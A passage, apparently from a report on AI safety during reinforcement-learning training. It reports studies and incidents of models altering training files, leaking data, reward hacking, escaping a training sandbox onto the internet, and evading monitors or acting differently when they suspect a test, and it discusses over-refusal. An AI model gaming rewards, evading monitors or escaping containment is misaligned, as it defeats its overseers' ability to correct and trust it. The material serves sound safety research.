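*The Missing Half* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines the possibility of harm before training ends. The researchers trained eight small models on ordinary coding problems and added background to the instructions. For example, a model might read that a file recorded its training performance and that developers might abandon the model if it did badly. They then checked whether the model's code did anything harmful, such as altering the file, deleting another model or leaking data.

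A third of the study's 108 sets of instructions gave only background and did not suggest any harmful action. On this third, Llama-3.1-8B had a risk score of 74.4%, and the other seven models scored between 3.3% and 29.2%. A single risky act at any point in training was enough to count against a set of instructions, so Llama's score doesn't mean that 74.4% of its rollouts were harmful.

Two of the safest models became much riskier when they worked as agents and found the background in a file.

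| Model | Background in the instructions | Background in a file |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 3.3% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 5.8% | 69.2% |

Zhang and colleagues also followed one case in which the instructions told the model to leak data. When the only reward was for correct code, leaks quickly became rare. The model usually couldn't both leak the data and write a working solution, so its harmful code earned little reward. A more capable model might manage both and keep its reward. When the researchers added a reward for following instructions, leaks became more common during training.

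The study shows that small models can do harm during training, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. The researchers designed the situations to elicit harmful behaviour, and they expect such behaviour to be sporadic under current training methods.

### Settling on a shortcut too early

Exploring less does not necessarily make an agent safer. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid puzzles written as text. In one puzzle, a short path crossed a square that carried a penalty only when a supervisor was present. A hidden score, not used in training, measured whether the agent behaved safely even without the supervisor.

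The models found the short path almost immediately, and GRPO reinforced it before they had tried the safer route often enough to learn it. The largest model reached about 40 points on the visible reward but only about 25 on the hidden score. All the models had started near the minimum on both, so training made this one safer, though by less than one would infer from its visible reward.

In a boat race, the agent earned points for crossing arrows but was supposed to complete laps. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to move back and forth over one arrow, which earned about 22 points. Their hidden score stayed near zero, while completing laps would have earned about 50.

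Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies on the puzzles. Giving credit for individual steps didn't help, and neither did showing the model more of its own history. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut. A small reward for randomness had no useful effect, while a larger one made the model's output incoherent.

There were exceptions. Models of every size learned to handle a puzzle whose layout changed after training, where the visible reward matched the real goal. In a separate test without training, telling a larger model to complete laps raised its hidden score in the boat race from −9 to 22. Clear instructions can therefore prevent some shortcuts, but this model still scored well below the maximum.

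### A procedure for training agents

The incidents and experiments support a procedure with five parts:

1. Confirm that each task has a permitted solution.
2. Reward the agent for stopping safely when it can't find one.
3. Isolate each rollout from other rollouts and from outside systems.
4. Monitor what the agent does while it is working.
5. Pause training after a serious warning, and roll back if the model has learned from the behaviour.

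The best way to check that a task is solvable is to run a known solution in the environment the agent will use. *Let It Flow* used this check and also estimated each task's difficulty from other models' success rates. It kept about 2,000 tasks of moderate difficulty from some 60,000 candidates and removed those that depended on unreliable outside services. Success rates alone can't show that a task is impossible, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing 100 attempts in a row.

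A task that passes this check can still become impossible if a service fails. OpenAI notes that the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every problem stays solvable. Solvable tasks also would not have prevented the mining at Alibaba, because the mining served no purpose in the task.

### Paying an agent to stop

Agents therefore need an incentive to stop when they get stuck. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Deliberately impossible tasks serve the same purpose, but Anthropic left them out of Mythos 5's training.

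Rewarding the agent for stopping isn't enough if cheating still gets a higher reward. Suppose that in eight attempts at an impossible task, the agent stops in four and gets 0.5 each time, keeps trying in three and gets nothing, and cheats in one and gets 1. Under GRPO, the advantage is about 0.4 for stopping and 1.9 for cheating, so training favours cheating more strongly. If the grader detects the cheating and gives it zero, the advantage becomes 1 for stopping and −1 for both cheating and continuing to try.

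The reward for stopping must also depend on whether the task is impossible. If stopping always earns 0.5, an agent with a 40% chance of solving a hard problem does better by giving up. Çağatan and Zhao saw a similar effect in a puzzle where every step deducted a point and stepping into water ended the attempt. Small models learned to head for the water, probably because drowning early lost fewer points than wandering. Deliberately impossible tasks avoid this problem because their designers know in advance that stopping is correct.

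Safety training also has to include tools. Anthropic reports that when it trained Claude 4, nearly all its harmlessness environments were conversations without tools. Adding tools to such environments substantially reduced harmful behaviour by agents, even though the tools were useless for the requests.

### Isolation and stopping a run

A sandbox protects other systems only if it is strict. Zhang and colleagues point out that some sandboxes allow network access by default and that developers may relax restrictions so that an agent can use its tools. Even inside a strict sandbox, an agent can disrupt training by filling the disk or using up memory.

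Monitoring helps only if somebody acts on the warning. An OpenAI team saw the message board and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know how significant these findings were. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all tool-use training of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

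OpenAI has paused training more than once. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the first pause on 18 August, after the July incident. On 20 September, an internal model got out of a restricted training environment (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours (Forkast, *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet*, 2026). Unlike the intrusion into Hugging Face, this incident happened during training.

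OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments whose boundaries the company tests with its strongest models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a separate system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and that is designed to stop the output if the system itself fails.

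Rolling back a model restores its earlier parameters, but it can't retrieve leaked data or repair a damaged server. It also helps little if training resumes in the same faulty environment, because the model can learn the same behaviour again.

### Whether penalties teach evasion

A developer could subtract reward whenever a monitor flags a rollout. Suppose cheating adds 1 point of reward, a flag subtracts 2, and the monitor flags 90% of cheating. Cheating then loses 0.8 points on average, so training discourages it. But if the monitor flags only 20% of a disguised form of cheating, that form gains 0.6 points on average, so training encourages it. The number of flags could then fall while the cheating continued.

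For a similar reason, Anthropic tries not to train on a model's chain of thought. Doing so might teach the model to hide its reasoning. After discovering that it had done so by accident in some runs, Anthropic added technical protections. Its monitor for evaluations blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a similar monitor for training but modified it to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

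Removing the explicit penalty may not be enough. If the monitor ends a rollout early, the agent loses its chance of a reward, which can have the same effect as a penalty. A developer could leave flagged rollouts out of the update, but any cheating that the monitor missed would still earn reward. Repairing the environment so that cheating earns no reward removes the incentive, even for cheating that the monitor would miss.

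Shen's penalty is harder to evade because it uses environment records that the agent can't edit, such as total resource use. However, engineers can write such exact checks only for rules they think of in advance.

For other misconduct, the chain of thought can be useful evidence. During OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations, some agents tried to mislead the automatic graders but said so openly in their reasoning. Agents may not always be this open. Anthropic found that its new monitors for reviewing transcripts afterwards would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. In tests, its live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

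## Measuring violations and comparing trade-offs

Whether a training run counts as safe depends on how the developer adds up the harm. Suppose two coffee robots train under a cost limit of 25 per rollout, and every rollout lasts 1,000 steps. Each robot goes through five stages of 100 rollouts, and its policy changes only between stages. The table gives the average cost per rollout.

| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
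|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold robot | 120 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Cautious robot | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The usual measures disagree about which run was safer.

| Measure | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Final cost: average cost per rollout of the last policy | 10 | 24 |
| Total cost: all costs during training | 27,000 | 12,000 |
| Cost rate: total cost divided by the number of steps | 0.054 | 0.024 |
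| Share of policies over the limit | 60% | 0% |
| Average excess over the limit, counting 0 for policies within it | 33 | 0 |

The bold robot ends up safer, but it did more than twice as much harm during training. If both robots trained in a simulator, only the harm they do after training matters. If they trained in a real café, the bold robot would need about 1,070 further deliveries before its lower rate of harm made up for the extra harm, and the people it hit during training would still have been harmed.

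Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate, computed from everything the agent does in training rather than from separate test rollouts. It allows comparisons between runs of different lengths, but they acknowledge that the average over a very long run can hide a bad start. If the bold robot continued for 1,500 more rollouts at a cost of 10 each, its total cost would rise to 42,000 while its cost rate fell to 0.021, below the cautious robot's. Two runs can also have the same cost rate even if the cost is steady in one and swings widely in the other.

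Tomilin and colleagues use the average excess divided by the limit, which is 1.32 for the bold robot. Under this measure, the cautious robot's 12,000 units of harm count as zero. Ray and colleagues prefer to count all costs, because equal costs usually carry equal risk.

### Rare and severe violations

High percentiles of cost can reveal the severe rollouts that an average hides. Suppose a policy has no cost in 96 of 100 rollouts and a cost of 500 in the other four. Its average cost of 20 is within the limit, but 4% of its rollouts are far over it. The 95th percentile of cost is 0 and the 99th is 500, so a developer who reports only the 95th percentile would miss the problem. The average over the worst 5% of rollouts is 400.

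It also matters whether a policy breaks the limit often or by a lot:

average excess = share of rollouts over the limit × average excess of those rollouts.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* compares two methods on a simulated four-legged robot. One exceeded its limit in 18% of rollouts and the other in 36%, but the average excess across all rollouts was about 2.2 for both, because the first method's violations were twice as large. On another robot, the method with the lower average cost exceeded the limit more often. The paper therefore recommends reporting both the violation rate and the excess.

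### What a clean record proves

Suppose the finished robot makes 300 test deliveries without a violation. If its true violation rate is p and the deliveries are independent, the chance of seeing no violations is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of test deliveries approximates this bound, giving 10% for 30 deliveries without a violation and 0.1% for 3,000. At the 1% bound, a café with 10,000 deliveries a year could still expect up to 100 violations a year, and the bound doesn't measure how serious they would be.

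The test also has to resemble later use. Three hundred deliveries down the same empty corridor are weak evidence about a crowded one. A language model can easily give 300 harmless answers even if it produces some kind of harmful answer once in several thousand samples.

A clean training record is weaker evidence than a clean test because the policy changes during training. If 300 different policies each complete one rollout without a violation, the 1% bound applies to their average violation rate, not to the last policy's. Suppose instead that the first 290 rollouts came from slow policies that never break the rule, and the last ten came from the faster final policy. Those ten clean rollouts are compatible with a violation rate of up to 26% for the final policy. The developer should stop training and test the finished policy on new rollouts.

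Picking the best of several saved policies creates a similar problem. If 20 policies each have a violation rate of 1%, any one of them has about a 5% chance of completing 300 rollouts without a violation, but the chance that at least one of them will is about 63%. A developer who tests all 20 and keeps one that had no violations has to test that policy again.

### Scoring a whole Pareto front

When a method produces many trade-offs, researchers often summarise them by their hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area between the front and a reference point that the researcher chooses. Suppose one method finds two safe policies that score (7, 5) and (5, 7) on speed and battery saving. Measured from (0, 0), each policy covers a rectangle of area 35, and the rectangles overlap by 25, so the hypervolume is 45. Another method that finds a single policy at (6.5, 6.5) ranks lower, with a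 hypervolume of 42.25.

Measured from (4, 4), however, the two policies cover an area of 5 and the single policy covers 6.25, so the single policy scores higher. Researchers should therefore fix the reference point before they see the results. They should also discard every policy over the cost limit before they calculate the front, because an unsafe policy at (9, 9) would raise the hypervolume, measured from (0, 0), to 81.

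### Safety Gym

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019, when researchers had no standard tests for safe exploration. Three simulated robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects. The layout changed at random in every rollout, so a robot couldn't memorise a safe route. Ray and colleagues tested three constrained methods in 18 environments, with a limit of 25 violations per 1,000-step rollout. The table gives averages relative to PPO without a limit.

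| Method | Reward | Final excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

TRPO is an older algorithm that, like PPO, keeps each policy update small. CPO earned the most reward of the three constrained methods, but Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below any agent that meets it. With the four-legged robot, the multiplier methods kept at most about 5% of the reward. These results come from three training runs per environment, with settings the researchers tuned by hand.

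### CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues published the much faster benchmark CRAX in June 2026. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. In one, a humanoid has to move forward under a low ceiling, and in another, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping some of its feet off the ground. They trained every method with ten random seeds per task and counted it as safe if its final policies had an average cost below 25.

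| Method | Safe, out of 24 | Highest reward among safe methods |
|---|---|---|
| Plain multiplier | 23 | 2 |
| FOCOPS, which limits each policy update | 20 | 6 |
| PID multiplier | 19 | 1 |
| P3O, which raises a penalty while costs are too high | 17 | 8 |
| CRPO | 14 | 3 |
| Fixed penalty | 12 | 1 |
| Saute RL | 6 | 1 |
| PPO, no limit | 3 | 2 |

The plain multiplier was the safest method at the end of training but seldom earned the most reward. P3O earned the most reward most often, but when Tomilin and colleagues compared the training histories of four methods on the easiest level, P3O exceeded the limit by the most on average in seven of the eight tasks. The PID multiplier exceeded the limit by less than the plain one wherever either broke it.

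A strict pass mark exaggerates some of these differences. CRPO failed five of the eight hardest tasks, but it missed by less than one unit in four of them. PPO without a limit reached an average cost of 461 in one task, which also counts as one failure. Some passes also mean little, because even PPO without a limit stayed below 25 in two of the easiest tasks.

The amount of reward lost by reducing cost varied widely across tasks. In the easiest navigation task, the plain multiplier had a cost of 25, compared with 100 for PPO without a limit, and earned only 6% less reward. In the easiest humanoid speed task, it had a cost of 12, compared with 1,153 for PPO, but earned 55% less reward. In the hardest version of the six-legged task, five methods met the limit with costs below 2 but earned almost no reward because they did not do the task.

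An unconstrained learner doesn't necessarily earn the highest reward achievable. In the hardest navigation task, P3O earned a reward of 56 within the cost limit, while PPO earned 26 without a limit. Learning from camera images was much harder, and on five of the eight tasks no method learned a meaningful policy from them, even without a cost limit.

### SafeOR-Gym

Nobody knows the best possible reward in the CRAX tasks, so we can't tell from the results how much of the loss was unavoidable. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) instead used nine industrial planning problems, such as scheduling power stations, managing stock and blending refinery products. Conventional optimisation software can exactly solve the versions without random events. The researchers tested eight learning algorithms, again with a cost limit of 25.

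In the basic power station problem, the best plan had an operating cost of 197,258. Two of the algorithms came within 12% of this while meeting the safety limit. P3O also met the limit, but its plan cost almost three times as much as the best one.

No algorithm met the limit in refinery blending, two versions of factory scheduling, or production planning for an air separation plant. In the air separation problem, every algorithm had a safety cost above 11,000. Ramanujam and colleagues attribute such failures partly to the structure of the problems. A small change in an action can start a different sequence of tasks or use up a resource that the plant needs later, so the learner gets no smooth signal. TRPO with a multiplier did best, meeting the limit in five of the eight main test cases.

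Ramanujam and colleagues ranked algorithms by αR − (1 − α)C, where R is reward and C is violation, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They tried 101 values of α and chose the algorithm that scored highest most often. In a maintenance problem, this rule selected two algorithms with a cost of 11,461, more than 450 times the limit, even though TRPO with a multiplier met the limit with a cost of 20. They acknowledge that rescaling can shrink large differences in violations. If the limit is a real requirement, it is better to exclude the algorithms that break it and rank the rest by reward.

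### Comparing methods fairly

Spoor and colleagues found that the best method can change with the limit, so a fair comparison plots reward against cost at several limits, or at several weights for methods without a limit. The plot also shows how much a stricter limit reduces reward. When Tomilin and colleagues tested the plain multiplier at limits of 15, 25 and 35, tightening the limit by 10 reduced reward much more than loosening it by 10 increased it.

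Settings that have nothing to do with safety can also determine how methods rank. On the box-pushing task in CRAX, tightening PPO's restriction on the size of each update raised the rewards of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of FOCOPS, which earned about 50. Researchers should give every method the same opportunity for tuning. If they tune on a real robot, they should also include the harm done during tuning in the total.

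The same method can succeed with one random seed and fail with another. Across CRAX's easiest tasks, the 95% confidence interval for a method's final score was about ±90% of the average with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. In two tasks, three seeds happened to give similar scores, so the interval was narrower than with 20 seeds. A report should therefore state the number of seeds and how many runs ended over the limit.

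For language models, a fair comparison also requires equal drift from the starting model. Drift is usually measured as the average of log(π/π₀) over the new model's answers, which is also the quantity penalized in training. Suppose one method reaches a helpfulness score of 3 at a drift of 5, and another reaches 4 at a drift of 20, with equal harm. The second method may be better, or it may only have pushed the model further, into a region where the reward model is less reliable. Plotting helpfulness and harm against drift helps to distinguish these explanations. Equal drift is only a rough control, because a model can drift a long way by changing its style.

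### When the judge makes the same mistakes

Most language model studies use another model to judge the answers. If the judge misses the same kinds of harm as the reward model, training can make that harm more common even as measured safety improves.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges misses 10% of harmful answers. A majority vote misses 2.8% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if all three miss the same answers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that judges from different companies may not fail independently. The paper recommends measuring how much their errors overlap on answers from the model trained against them, rather than relying on accuracy on a standard test set.

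A stronger judge can help. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers in which the one written with user feedback should be preferred. On a small model's answers, a much stronger judge chose correctly 80.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% when the small model judged its own answers. On a larger model's answers, the same strong judge chose correctly only 54.6% of the time, about as often as the larger model itself. Developers of the most capable models may not have a judge much stronger than the model they want to test.

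Even a judge that never changes can favour a new version of a model. Suppose two versions both give harmful answers 10% of the time, and the judge detects 90% of the old version's harmful answers but only 60% of the new version's. The measured rate falls from 9% to 6% although the actual rate is the same. Li (2026) found this kind of error when judges assessed 35 publicly released coding agents in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*. The judges accepted failed repairs more often when the agent was more capable. In eight cases, their verdicts alone indicated an improvement that software tests could not confirm.

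Correcting the judge with error rates from the old version raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Rechecking the judge on a fixed set of old outputs doesn't help, because that set contains none of the new version's mistakes. Li recommends checking fresh outputs from both versions on the same tasks. The study concerned faulty code, but the same check applies to harmful answers.

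*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compares its judge's scores with human ratings. Its three authors rated 150 answers from 11 models without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score. The judge's scores matched their ratings almost as well as their ratings matched one another, but the judge rated some kinds of answer as less harmful than the authors did. The paper therefore uses the judge to track changes during training, not to measure the absolute level of harm.

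### Refusals and suspected tests

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect harm score, much as the six-legged robot met its limit without walking. But on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, it handles only half of them correctly. Evaluations should therefore report the harm score together with the share of harmless requests that the model answers properly. The harmless requests should include some that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, because models are most likely to over-refuse those.

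A model that suspects it is being tested may also act more carefully because it expects a grade, or less carefully because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Suppose a model passes 300 tests, but in 270 of them its reasoning mentions that it might be in a test. If suspicion changes its behaviour, only the other 30 tests are evidence about ordinary use, and the upper bound on its violation rate rises from 1% to about 10%.

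Developers can reduce this problem by testing with realistic tasks and with the instructions and software the model will have when deployed. OpenAI found in its tests after the Hugging Face intrusion that these conditions can matter a great deal. Developers can also compare how the model behaves when it mentions suspecting a test and when it doesn't, although a model can suspect a test without writing that down.
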